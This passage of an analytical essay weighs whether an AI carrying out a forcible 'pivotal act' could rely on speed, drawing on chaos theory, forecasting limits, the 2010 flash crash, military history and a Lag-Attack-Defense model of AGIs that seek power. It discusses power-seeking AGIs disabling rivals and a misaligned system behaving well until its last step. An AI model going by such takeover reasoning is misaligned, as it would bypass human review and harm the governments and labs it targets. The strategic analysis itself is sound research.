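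Researchers also disagree about whether AI weather models are evidence about the limit of prediction. Selz and Craig gave six of them starting states that differed by a thousandth of normal uncertainty, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some behaved as if better measurements could extend forecasts forever. Others showed a limit, but it came from numerical noise, and in two models that noise disappeared on a different kind of processor. The 2025 Vonich and Hakim paper suggests that small-scale errors may affect the large scale only weakly, in which case leaving them out is not a serious flaw. Physics-based models show a stronger effect, although they are simulations too. On either view, a planner can't get a forecast for a particular day four weeks ahead.

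Longer forecasts cannot predict the weather on a particular day. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) predicts only the slowly varying parts of the atmosphere, from two weeks to two months ahead, a period forecasters call the predictability desert. It roughly matches the leading European physics-based ensemble and does better on several measures in weeks five and six. Running an ordinary AI weather model for longer is a poor substitute. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year and found that some forecasts became unstable, some drifted, and some failed to reproduce the seasons.

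### Brains and the people who have them

AI Impacts says that chaos in neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second. It concludes that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original's activity within about a second.

That is slightly too strict, because the horizon is a multiple of the Lyapunov time. If the tolerable error is a million times the initial error, the multiple is ln(10⁶), or about 14. If it is a trillion times, the multiple is about 28. The conclusion hardly changes, because with a Lyapunov time of one second, even measurements precise enough for the larger multiple would give a forecast of less than half a minute.

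The argument is weaker at the step from neurons to the whole brain. Individual neurons and small networks of them behave chaotically in some conditions and not in others. Recordings of the whole brain's electrical activity look unpredictable, but researchers find it hard to tell whether they show chaos or noise, except in special cases such as an epileptic seizure. Heninger and Johnson accept that nobody has settled whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

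People are still predictable in many ways, and AI Impacts gives several reasons why its argument allows for this. The parts of the brain that govern a particular behaviour may not be chaotic when it happens. If they are, the chaos may have stable statistics. A human forecaster can also imagine being in the other person's place, which works fairly well because their brains are built alike. In the forum discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one commenter added that it would be crazy to expect to forecast somebody's exact thoughts hours or days ahead. Another pointed out that people manipulate each other all the time without being superintelligent.

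Both comments seem right, and they show why the variable matters. Whether a guard will follow a written procedure that she has followed every night for six years is probably predictable months in advance. Whether she will find something odd tonight and ring her supervisor within ten minutes is much harder to predict. AI Impacts suggests that beyond the Lyapunov time, rules of thumb about people might beat a detailed simulation, as climate records beat a weather model after ten days. A superintelligence might have much better rules of thumb than ours, but they would still give it only probabilities, so a plan that depends on one person doing a particular thing could still fail, however fast it runs.

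### Crowds and governments

Groups can be easier to predict than individuals because many individual quirks average out, but they can also be harder to predict because people copy one another and small accidents grow into large effects.

*Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to find the limit on how accurately a social system can be predicted. The researchers tried to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread, using a very large amount of data on the users, the content and how earlier posts had done. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. The models could predict which kinds of user tend to get a large audience, but mostly not which of their posts would spread widely.

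To test whether more data would help, Martin and colleagues then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they could give the forecaster perfect knowledge. High accuracy was possible in principle, but only if all the posts were alike in quality and the forecaster knew that quality exactly. Slight variation in quality, or a small error in judging it, greatly lowered the maximum accuracy. They concluded that their models were already close to the realistic limit, and that other social systems were probably even less predictable. The second conclusion is an extrapolation, because sharing a link is a small, impulsive decision, quite unlike a cabinet's decision about whether to send troops.

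The most relevant evidence on longer-term political prediction is a 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues of forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997. The experts estimated the chances of certain changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would move. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, so this is a favourable case compared with predicting how several governments would react to a sudden act by an AI developer, which would be a fast and unfamiliar process.

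A defender of the fast-action reply can object that all these forecasters were human or used weak models. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares people and AI systems on questions about events that have not happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers. It scores forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 0.101 for the best language model. It projected that the models would catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

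Much stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may already have closed. Parity would show that AI can match the best human forecasters, but it would reveal little about how much more accurate forecasts could get. Later scores would be more informative. If each new generation of models kept beating the last by a wide margin on political questions, much of what looks unpredictable now would turn out to be predictable. If scores levelled off while the models kept improving at everything else, a hard limit on prediction would be the more likely explanation. ForecastBench has run only since 2024, so it can't yet show how well anyone forecasts five years ahead.

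None of this gives a Lyapunov time for a political system, and nobody seems to have measured one. Nobody can start a parliament several times from almost the same state and watch the runs separate, as Selz and Craig did with a simulated atmosphere, and there is no agreed list of variables that would describe a parliament's state. So "horizon" is used only by analogy for politics. It means the point where the best forecasts stop beating a rule of thumb, which may have nothing to do with exponential error growth.

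### Chaos, ignorance and opponents who adapt

A forecast can fail because small errors grew exponentially (chaos), because the forecaster lacked available information, or because someone changed their behaviour in response to the forecast. Only chaos limits every possible intelligence, which matters because the reply is about an AI far more capable than today's forecasters.

Earthquakes are a good example of ignorance. AI Impacts thinks the slow churning of the Earth's mantle that drives them is unlikely to have a Lyapunov time shorter than 100,000 years, so chaos in the mantle is no obstacle on human timescales. Earthquakes are hard to predict partly because it is so hard to measure what is happening inside a fault. Better instruments might help a lot with that. (They may not be enough, since the rocks also break on a much faster timescale than the mantle moves.)

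A market forecast can become wrong because people act on it. If traders discover that a share always rises on Fridays, they buy on Thursday and the pattern disappears. AI Impacts therefore suggests treating markets as anti-inductive, meaning that a pattern becomes less reliable once people have noticed it. A rival laboratory or an army also becomes less predictable if it suspects that somebody is modelling it.

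How much an opponent's adaptation limits prediction depends on the opponent's abilities relative to the planner's. A planner who is far enough ahead may predict the adaptation too, and if the planner's interest is still secret, the opponent may not adapt at all. Acting quickly also helps, because an opponent can change less in an hour than in a month, though speed doesn't make up for what the planner doesn't know. But opponents can also choose to be unpredictable. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay noted that an agent can base its decisions on a source of randomness that it trusts nobody else can influence. If a patrol picks its route from the output of a well-isolated physical device, no amount of intelligence will reveal tomorrow's route, because physics limits how well that output can be predicted.

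Some commenters doubted that chaos should be treated as a special case. One argued that chaos describes an observer's relation to a system, so a system that is chaotic to people might be perfectly predictable to a more intelligent observer. Another replied that a deterministic system is still sensitive to its starting state, and that even a reasoner who understood the laws perfectly would need perfect knowledge of that state. The reply is correct about real chaos, but the first commenter still has a point about systems that people call chaotic only because they find them confusing, which probably include much of politics.

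These causes are very hard to tell apart in practice. Vonich and Hakim could not say how much of a weather forecast error came from the starting state and how much from the model, even though meteorologists have decades of worldwide records and equations they trust. Political systems are far less well understood, so there is little basis for claiming either that a political forecast failed because of chaos, and so would defeat a superintelligence too, or that a superintelligence would have got it right.

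### How one step can decide the plan

The table gives rough estimates for the systems a step might depend on. The confidence ratings are judgments about the evidence above.

| What the step needs to know | Estimated horizon | Kind of evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather on a particular day | About 10 days in practice, 2–3 weeks at most | Forecast records and physics-based simulations; disputed hindcasts suggest about 30 days | High for the practical figure, moderate for the maximum |
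| Slow tropical climate patterns | Possibly years | Lyapunov time of about 7 years in one simplified model | Low |
| Exact activity of a brain | Seconds | Studies of neurons, extended to the whole brain | Moderate |
| A person's settled habits | Perhaps months or years | Everyday experience | Low for any number |
| Which online post will spread | No useful horizon; under half the variation is predictable beforehand | Large study of Twitter, with simulations | High for Twitter, low elsewhere |
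| Slow political change | Years for some subjects, less for others | Expert forecasts over up to 25 years | Low to moderate |
| Governments' reaction to an unprecedented act | Unknown | No direct evidence | None |
| An opponent who randomises | None beyond the odds the opponent sets | Reasoning from how random devices work | High if the device is secure |

Suppose a plan has four steps, each with an invented probability of going as forecast if the earlier steps did. The AI's calculations are right with probability 0.99, the equipment works with probability 0.97, and the sky is clear on the chosen day, three days away, with probability 0.95. Several governments must then refrain from using force for a week, and the best available forecast puts the probability of that at 0.55. The whole plan has a 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.55, or about 50%, chance of going as forecast.

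Perfecting the first three steps would raise this only to 55%, while raising the last step alone to 0.8 would raise it to 73%. Doing the first three in an hour instead of two days would not change the fourth, because the governments' week begins after the other steps are finished. The fourth step's 0.55 is also the least reliable of the four estimates. An error of a few points in the weather estimate would barely change the plan's chance of success, but if the true figure for the governments is 0.2, that chance is 18%.

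When a step depends on a difficult forecast, the obvious remedy is to change the plan so that it doesn't need the forecast. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that people with an aligned AI would not ask it to predict unpredictable things. They would ask it for plans to solve their problem, and it would come up with ones that don't rely on such predictions. This is good advice for many steps. For example, a planner who can't forecast cloud cover can use radar, which works through cloud.

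It is harder to keep the plan from depending on how governments react, because a pivotal act has to stop them too, and they can respond with military force. The planner could use an AI powerful enough to succeed whatever they do, or get their agreement beforehand. An agreement would replace much of the guesswork about their reaction with a commitment, but the act would have to wait for the negotiations.

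## Weigh speed against the chance to correct errors

The forecast period for a step starts when the planner last commits, so a planner who keeps observing and adjusting can keep restarting it. A captain on a six-week ocean crossing needs a forecast only for the next few days, because she can get a new one a few days later.

A planner can therefore keep errors within tolerance in two ways. One is to finish before the predictability horizon, as the fast-action reply proposes. The other is to use feedback, observing results during the act and correcting the next step. With feedback, the horizon limits only the time between corrections, so the plan as a whole can last much longer.

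### A worked example

Suppose errors grow at a rate λ of 1 per day, so they multiply by about 2.7 each day. The planner starts with an error of 0.01 and can tolerate an error of 1, in any unit. (These numbers are invented.) The horizon is then ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 days.

Without correction, a three-day act ends with an error of 0.01 × e³, or about 0.2, which is well within tolerance, but a 30-day act fails on the fifth day. If the planner brings the error back to 0.01 every four days, the error never exceeds 0.01 × e⁴, or about 0.55, and the act succeeds whether it takes 30 days or 300.

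Now suppose the planner rushes and doesn't test the equipment or repeat the measurements, so the starting error is 0.1. The horizon falls to 2.3 days, and the three-day act ends with an error of 2.0, twice what the plan can tolerate. The rushed act would have to finish in about 17 hours to end as accurately as the careful three-day version. A single correction halfway through the rushed three-day act would also keep its error within what the plan can tolerate.

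Corrections also take time. A correction based on a day-old observation reduces the error only to 0.027, and four days later the error has grown to 1.5. The interval between corrections plus the delay between observation and correction must therefore be shorter than the horizon.

| Act | Starting error | Corrections | Largest error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.01 | None | 0.20 | Succeeds |
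| 30 days | 0.01 | Every 4 days, no delay | 0.55 | Succeeds |
| 30 days | 0.01 | Every 4 days, 1-day delay | 1.48 | Fails |
| 30 days | 0.01 | Every 3 days, 1-day delay | 0.55 | Succeeds |
| 3 days, rushed | 0.1 | None | 2.0 | Fails |
| 3 days, rushed | 0.1 | Once, halfway | 0.45 | Succeeds |
| 16 hours, rushed | 0.1 | None | 0.19 | Succeeds |

If the planner misses one correction on the four-day schedule, the error passes 1 about 15 hours later. A planner who corrects every two days can miss one and still succeed.

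Heninger's pinball example illustrates the same point with real dimensions. The player's launcher is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre. If the player could also nudge the ball back on course with that accuracy every third bounce, the error would grow to only about 12.5 mm before each nudge. That is less than the 20 mm radius of a disk, so by this simplified calculation the ball could keep bouncing indefinitely.

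A result from control theory explains how feedback gets around the limits on measurement. According to *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014), a controller must receive information at a minimum rate to hold an unstable linear system in place. That rate, in bits per unit of time, is the sum of the base-two logarithms of the factors by which the growing errors multiply in each unit. In the worked example, the minimum is log₂ e, or 1.44 bits a day, which is 43 bits over 30 days.

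Without feedback, a 30-day act would need a starting error of about 10⁻¹³. Specifying the starting state that precisely also takes about 43 bits, so a planner needs the same amount of information with or without feedback. Feedback lets the planner collect it gradually, after errors have grown large enough to see. Otherwise, the planner must have it all at the start, including details far too small to measure.

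Even a system with a thousand such growing errors would need only about 1,440 bits a day, less than a short email. A planner is more likely to lack access to the right measurements and some means of acting on them. The formula also applies only to linear systems. For nonlinear systems, holding the system near a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019).

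### Steering with small pushes

In forum debates about chaos and superintelligence, several people objected that the argument covers prediction but not control. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay suggested calling chaotic systems "steerable". Because small differences grow, someone who knows a system's current state and how it works can move it a long way with a very weak push. A critic of the pinball article added that fast control, good prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. Fusion researchers confine extremely chaotic plasmas with fairly simple control systems that react very quickly.

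Another forum writer gave the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, which swings chaotically. Vibrating it fast enough forces it into a predictable upright position. This works without forecasts or sensors because the vibration makes small errors shrink instead of grow.

Physicists have worked on this problem for decades. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to turn chaotic motion into regular motion with small adjustments. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many regular, repeating paths. It keeps passing close to them but can't stay on one, because any small deviation grows. The method works as follows:

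1. Observe the system for long enough to find some of these paths and measure how fast deviations from them grow.
2. Choose the path that gives the best performance.
3. Wait until the system comes close to it.
4. Slightly change some adjustable setting, so that the next pass brings the system onto a line along which deviations shrink.
5. Observe every later pass and adjust again when necessary.

The controller can be built from past measurements, without the system's equations. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method on a physical system and switched it between two regular motions at will. Ott and colleagues argued that chaos can be an advantage, because a small push can select among many quite different kinds of motion in a chaotic system but barely changes a system that already moves regularly.

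The main drawback is waiting. The weaker the permitted push, the closer the system must come to the chosen path before control can begin. In the paper's main numerical example, the formula implies that a push ten times weaker makes the average wait about 15 times as long. Noise can also knock the system off the path, and then the wait starts again.

Later researchers reduced some of these drawbacks. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) used the sensitivity to direct a system to a chosen state quickly, even with noise, although their simple procedure is for systems that one variable can approximately describe. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, dealt with systems that change at least as fast as the controller can measure, calculate and act. They calculated each push one or more cycles in advance, which gives the controller enough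 time but means it relies on a forecast for those cycles.

This research refutes the claim that nobody can control what they can't predict far ahead, but it gives less support to a pivotal act. The 1990 method relies on the system repeatedly returning near the same path, which lets the controller learn from earlier passes and wait for a good one, whereas a pivotal act happens once. Ott and colleagues also stabilise motions that already exist within the chaos, and say they do not expect small pushes to create very different ones. A world in which nobody can build dangerous AI may not be close to anything that world politics does by itself.

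Weather control is probably the closest thing to a large-scale test, and is still at an early stage. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) describes two practical programmes. In Project Stormfury, aircraft dropped silver iodide into hurricanes to try to weaken them. Japan's current Moonshot programme aims to make heavy rainfall less intense by 2050.

Researchers have only recently begun to test the control of chaos in realistic simulations. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) applies a method that compares many forecasts to find small but effective pushes to a simulated tropical cyclone, apparently for the first time. The paper also reports that in experiments that assume the forecaster's model is perfect, small perturbations that exploit chaos "cannot be robustly found". If so, finding them should be at least as hard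 in the real atmosphere, where the model is imperfect.

*Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026) proposes the more modest goal of stopping errors from growing within a limited region for a limited time, using only a few weak interventions. The same equipment can hold the system to some paths more easily than others. This might be enough for a pivotal act, since its planner only has to keep errors from growing until the act is complete, and can choose a plan partly for how easy it is to correct.

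Controlling even a simple model requires constant adjustment. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) uses a very small model of the atmosphere with seasons and added noise, and the controller recalculates its push at every time step.

### Losing contact, and others who steer

A planner can steer a chaotic system only while they can observe and influence it, as one commenter pointed out. The double pendulum falls over when the vibration stops. In the worked example, a planner who loses contact just after a correction has 4.6 days left, and one who loses contact just before a correction has about 15 hours.

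A pivotal act could easily cut off its own feedback. Once it became visible, governments and companies would presumably disconnect networks, change passwords, close sites and stop publishing information. The operators might lose most of their observations just when they need them.

The same commenter pointed out that opponents are also steering events, and that those with tighter feedback loops can cancel someone's influence with much less intelligence, unless that influence reliably disables them. In the worked example, a push of 0.01 takes 4.6 days to grow to a size of 1. An opponent who checks every day finds it when it is only 0.027 and can reverse it with an equally small push. Even an opponent who can't see anything smaller than 0.1 will notice it after 2.3 days, half the time it needs to reach 1. To reach 1 before the next daily check, the first push must be about 0.37.

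Very weak steering therefore works best on a system that nobody else is trying to control, such as a pinball or a storm over the ocean. To steer an organisation that is trying to stick to its plans, the planner must intervene forcefully or disable the organisation's ability to correct itself. Disabling that ability amounts to an attack, and the planner must then predict how that attack will go.

### Two benefits of speed

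People often confuse two benefits of acting fast. Speed leaves less time for errors to grow and less time for opponents to react. The growth rate λ determines the value of the first benefit, and the opponents' reaction time determines the value of the second.

Acting faster can make predictions more accurate and leave opponents less time to respond, but a planner can easily gain one benefit without the other. Shortening the three-day act to one day reduces its final error from 0.20 to 0.027, but both errors are within tolerance, so the added accuracy makes no difference. If opponents need two days to respond, though, the shorter act decides the outcome because it finishes before they can. In a system like pinball, acting faster doesn't improve accuracy at all but still gives opponents less time. When an operation depends on the weather and nobody opposes it, acting faster helps only by improving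 accuracy.

An act that "would be over before anyone could react" could still go wrong because its planners had misjudged the starting conditions, so its speed doesn't answer the objection from chaos.

Feedback improves accuracy but gives opponents more time. Suppose they have a 5% chance each day of wrecking an act once it is visible. A three-day act then has an 86% chance of escaping interference, while the 30-day act with corrections has only a 21% chance. If the daily risk is 0.1%, the figures are 99.7% and 97%, and the slower act gives up very little safety in return for seven chances to correct mistakes. (Opponents probably become more dangerous as they learn more, so a constant daily risk flatters the slow act.)

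A reasonable plan might combine long, well-checked stages that nobody opposes with a short stage in the open. That helps only if the open stage doesn't contain the hardest forecasts, but governments' reactions, which are hard to predict, would come during that stage or just after it.

### What a fast act gives up

The most direct drawback of speed is that the operators see less. An act that lasts an hour may finish before anybody can confirm that its first step worked. Faster sensors help if the evidence already exists, but some evidence takes time to appear. For example, the operators may learn that a rival had a spare copy of its system only when the rival tries to use it.

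Human review is probably the hardest thing to keep. In the worked example, if people take two days to examine the results and approve a correction, they must start a new review at least every 2.6 days. If they take five days, no schedule works, because the information is too old by the time they finish. An AI that makes its own corrections can avoid this delay, but then nobody checks the corrections before they take effect.

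Defenders can reply that the people should review the plan beforehand. They could spend the whole preparation phase examining it, agree on what the system may do, and set conditions under which it must stop automatically. That seems right for problems they can foresee, but results can reveal problems that nobody thought of when reviewing the plan.

The chance to correct errors matters most if the system is misaligned. The argument for fast action depends on the AI being aligned, but the operators could not be certain that it is. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it is misaligned. If the act is too fast to interrupt, all of that risk remains. If a slower act allowed seven reviews, each with an independent 30% chance of exposing the problem, the chance of missing it every time would be 0.7⁷, or about 8%. The remaining risk would then fall from 10% to about 0.8%.

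That calculation overstates the value of review. Seven reviews by the same people would tend to miss the same things, and a misaligned system that understood its situation might behave well until the last step. Stopping halfway may also be dangerous, because rivals may know about the act and still be able to retaliate. A chance to stop is worth a lot only if the plan includes stages at which stopping is safe, and adding them usually takes more time.

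An obvious way to shorten an act is to do many things at once, but this also makes errors harder to catch. A planner that takes ten actions in sequence can check each result before starting the next. If it takes all ten at once, it has to predict in advance how any of the 45 pairs might interfere with each other. Other people's automated systems may respond too.

### The flash crash of 2010

A well-documented case of fast automated systems interacting badly occurred in US financial markets on 6 May 2010. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal regulators of futures and securities, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's timings and adds an analysis of the trading records.

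At 2:32 p.m., on a day when markets were already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to target a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. At first, high-frequency traders, who use computers to trade in fractions of a second, and other buyers absorbed the sales.

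By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and prices were falling rapidly. At 2:45:28 buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the drop. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that the contract fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23.

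Frequent corrections don't help if they respond to the wrong variable. The selling program checked the market every minute, but it measured volume instead of price, which was what mattered. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day, so a fixed 9% share meant selling nearly eight times as fast. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official report, the program kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising.

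Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. As prices fell, these firms took the last remaining buy orders at the best prices while selling their own holdings. On a calm day, each firm's strategy would only have sped up price changes slightly. The crash could worsen without any firm intending it, and testing one program by itself would probably not have revealed the danger.

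The pause supports the case for fast action in one respect, because it was automatic and no person could have assessed the market and intervened within five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening. US stock exchanges introduced automatic five-minute pauses for individual shares after the crash. For S&P 500 futures outside US trading hours, the rules in CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* now require a two-minute pause if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour.

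The exchange had advantages that the operators of a pivotal act would lack. It had the authority to stop everyone trading the contract at once, and traders had a rough idea of what the shares were worth, so prices had a level to return to. Even so, the pause didn't immediately help other markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities were made at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Similarly, operators who paused their own AI could not pause a rival's systems or an army's.

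The comparison is also limited in the other direction, because the crash involved many programs from different owners with no shared plan, while one AI carrying out all the steps of an act could coordinate those steps. But it would have much less control over how other systems responded.

### Speed in war

Many proposed pivotal acts would look like acts of war to the countries they affected. The political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues that the first country to use AGI in war would gain less from its speed than people tend to assume. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, he accepts that AGI could overwhelm local defences, for example with drone swarms, but argues that several things would prevent the country from turning quick successes into the political result it wanted.

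Nuclear weapons are the clearest obstacle. As long as they are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, a country that attacks a nuclear power risks intolerable damage from even one surviving weapon. Suppose an opponent has 100 hidden weapons and an AI could disable each with 99% reliability, independently of the others. The chance of disabling all of them would be about 37%. At 99.9% reliability it would be about 90%, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that the opponent could still launch a nuclear attack. An AI that could reliably locate every weapon would change this, and Weisiger lists that among the "wonder-weapons" people imagine. But anyone whose proposal depends on such an AI has to show that it would exist.

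He also argues that innovations in war provoke counter-innovations. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple netting. Successful weapons become obvious targets, so an army using AGI would have to keep replacing its equipment, and its rate of resupply would limit what it could do.

A defender of the fast-action reply could say that these obstacles apply only to long campaigns, because opponents can't invent a new defence in two days and an act that short may need no resupply. That is a fair point about carrying out the act, but the operators would face the same obstacles if they had to keep using force afterward.

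Acting quickly is less helpful against Weisiger's political argument. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq, yet it could not impose the kind of government it wanted. He thinks AGI might make this harder, because people who suspected they were hearing its propaganda would resist more strongly. An act that destroyed hardware might not need anybody's consent at first, but one that required other countries to close their AI projects would.

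His evidence comes from wars between human-led armies, and he discusses AGI in general, while most pivotal acts assume a far more capable system. This weakens his claims about what a system could do on the battlefield more than his claims about nuclear retaliation, where a single failure is enough for catastrophe.

He also doubts that greater intelligence would remove the need to gamble, since capable opponents avoid being predictable. His example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and moved troops toward the Ardennes, they could have surrounded the attacking army. The attack was fast enough because the defenders were slow to correct their mistake, and the German planners could not have known beforehand how slow they would be.

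## Compare what speed gives attackers and defenders

An AI developer can't count on its opponents being as slow as the Allied generals of 1940, since rivals may soon have a similar system that speeds up their planning just as much. Anyone judging a plan that relies on speed therefore has to consider what happens if the other side gets faster too.

The operators of a forcible pivotal act want to protect people from dangerous AI, but they do so by attacking projects that other people own and guard. If the contest is offence-dominant, meaning that attacking is easier or cheaper than defending, an aligned system that moves first has a good chance of succeeding, but one that moves second is in danger for the same reason. If defending is easier, the act is harder to carry out but also less necessary, because ordinary defences might cope with whatever rivals build.

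The worst case for the act is that defenders have the advantage at the targets it must reach and attackers have it elsewhere. A rival's data centre may be well guarded, for example, while power grids and hospitals are easy to attack. The operators would then have to get past the data centre's defences to prevent attacks on the grids and hospitals. The proposer therefore has to show that attackers have the advantage against the particular targets the act must reach, not just in general.

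### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of this kind of race, in a paper they circulated as a draft and seem not to have published since. They imagine several AGIs that seek power and act on their own, and ask whether one will end up in control or several will coexist. In the basic version there are only two, and the answer depends on three lengths of time:

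- attack time (AT), which the first AGI needs to plan and execute an attack
- defence time (DT), which the second needs to plan and execute a defence
- lag (LT), by which the second trails the first.

Both AGIs also need a takeoff time (TT) between coming into existence and being able to attack or defend. If the first one starts at time zero, its earliest possible attack comes at TT + AT. The second one starts later, so its earliest possible defence comes at LT + TT + DT. TT appears on both sides and cancels, so the first AGI prevails when

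**AT < LT + DT**

If a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, the first AGI wins even if the lag is zero. If the lag is longer than the attack time, it wins however quick the defence is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days. They assign invented probabilities to the six possible orderings of the three times, and the orderings in which the attacker is certain to win add up to 92%. The attacker's overall chance of winning would be a little higher, since it might also win in some of the remaining 8%.

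Attack time includes planning, so it covers both preparation and execution. The group that prepares for 546 days and then acts in two has an attack time of 548 days. Suppose its nearest rival is 90 days behind and needs 100 days to build a defence. The group would have to finish its attack within 190 days, so it would be almost a year too late.

The model makes eight assumptions:

1. The leader can only attack or pursue other goals, and the follower can only defend or pursue other goals.
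2. Each attacks or defends as soon as it can.
3. Both know which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two of them.
5. An attack succeeds if, and only if, the target has not completed a defence.
6. There is only one round.
7. Neither knows what the other has chosen.
8. They can't avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four assumptions in later versions, but some of the others matter a lot for a pivotal act. They define an attack as something that permanently disempowers an undefended target, so they leave out the whole holding phase. They also assume that a completed defence stops every later attack.

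The restriction to two actors also overstates the attacker's chances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that with more rivals, the attacker must satisfy a separate inequality for each one, and probably needs longer for each attack because it has to divide its resources. If an aligned system had an independent 90% chance of beating each of five rivals, it would have only a 59% chance of beating all five.

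They also doubt that the model suits conflicts between AI and people. It is based on cybersecurity, where a single attack might disable an AI completely, while a conflict with humanity would probably look more like a conventional war. There is also no obvious way to say how far humans "lag" behind an AGI. Since the opponents of a pivotal act would include human-run laboratories and governments, the model is more useful for showing which side a change would help than for predicting who would win.

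The assumption that nobody bargains is easier to defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a follower has little reason to make concessions if the leader would still gain by attacking afterward. Goldstein later applied a bargaining model of war to conflicts between AI and humanity in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, and argued that the two sides would be especially likely to lack good information about each other's strength and to be unable to trust each other's promises. Even so, a laboratory's owners might accept a deal that a power-seeking AGI would refuse.

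### What happens when everyone speeds up

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose limiting the resources available to AGIs as one way to prevent a single winner. In their example, an attack takes 100 units of time and the defender needs 101 (a lag of 51 plus a defence time of 50), so the attacker narrowly wins. If scarcity makes attack and defence take 50% longer but doesn't change the lag, the attack takes 150 and the defender needs 126, so the attack fails.

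Reversing the example shows how greater speed can help the attacker. This extension is not in their draft, but it starts from another set of their numbers. If attack takes 30 days, defence takes 3 days and the lag is 15 days, the attack fails because defence and lag together take only 18 days. If attack and defence both become ten times faster and the lag stays the same, the attack takes 3 days, while defence and lag together take 15.3. The attack now succeeds, although neither side has become faster relative to the other.

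If both sides speed up by a factor k, the attack succeeds when AT/k < LT + DT/k. Multiplying through by k gives

**AT < k·LT + DT**

So making both sides k times faster has the same effect as making the leader's head start k times longer at the old speed. In this example, the outcome changes once k exceeds (30 − 3)/15, or 1.8.

The result depends on the lag staying at 15 days. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, all three times keep their original proportions and the attack fails again, because it takes 3 days and the follower is ready in 1.8. After a tenfold speed-up, the follower is safe only if the lag falls below 2.7 days, a reduction of at least 5.6-fold.

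| Case | Attack time | Defence time | Lag | Lag plus defence | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 3 | 15 | 18 | Fails |
| Both sides 10 times faster | 3 | 0.3 | 15 | 15.3 | Succeeds |
| Lag also 5 times shorter | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 | Succeeds |
| Lag also 10 times shorter | 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | Fails |
| As above, but defence includes 2 days of human approval | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.6 | Succeeds |
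| As above, but attack also includes 5 days of human review | 7.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.6 | Fails |

In the last two rows, not everything speeds up equally. One forum commenter argued that if attack and defence both get faster, neither should gain, unless some part of the defence has a fixed duration, such as waiting for people to respond. In the fifth row, two of the defence's original three days are human approval, which AI does not shorten, and this delay lets the attack succeed. In the last row, five of the attack's original thirty days are human review. An attacker whose operators insist on reviewing its work therefore loses more from acceleration than one that works without review.

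The result changes little when the exact times are uncertain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the three times in the starting case bell-shaped distributions, with standard deviations of 3 days for attack and lag and 1 day for defence, and calculate a 0.3% chance that the attack succeeds. If attack and defence become ten times faster, the uncertainty about them shrinks tenfold, and the lag stays the same, the chance rises to more than 99.99%.

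A hostile leader gains as much from acceleration as an aligned one. The model also covers a follower that attacks a defending leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show that this attack succeeds only if AT + LT < DT. If both sides are k times faster, the condition becomes AT + k·LT < DT, which is harder to satisfy. So equal acceleration with a constant lag helps the leader whether it attacks or defends.

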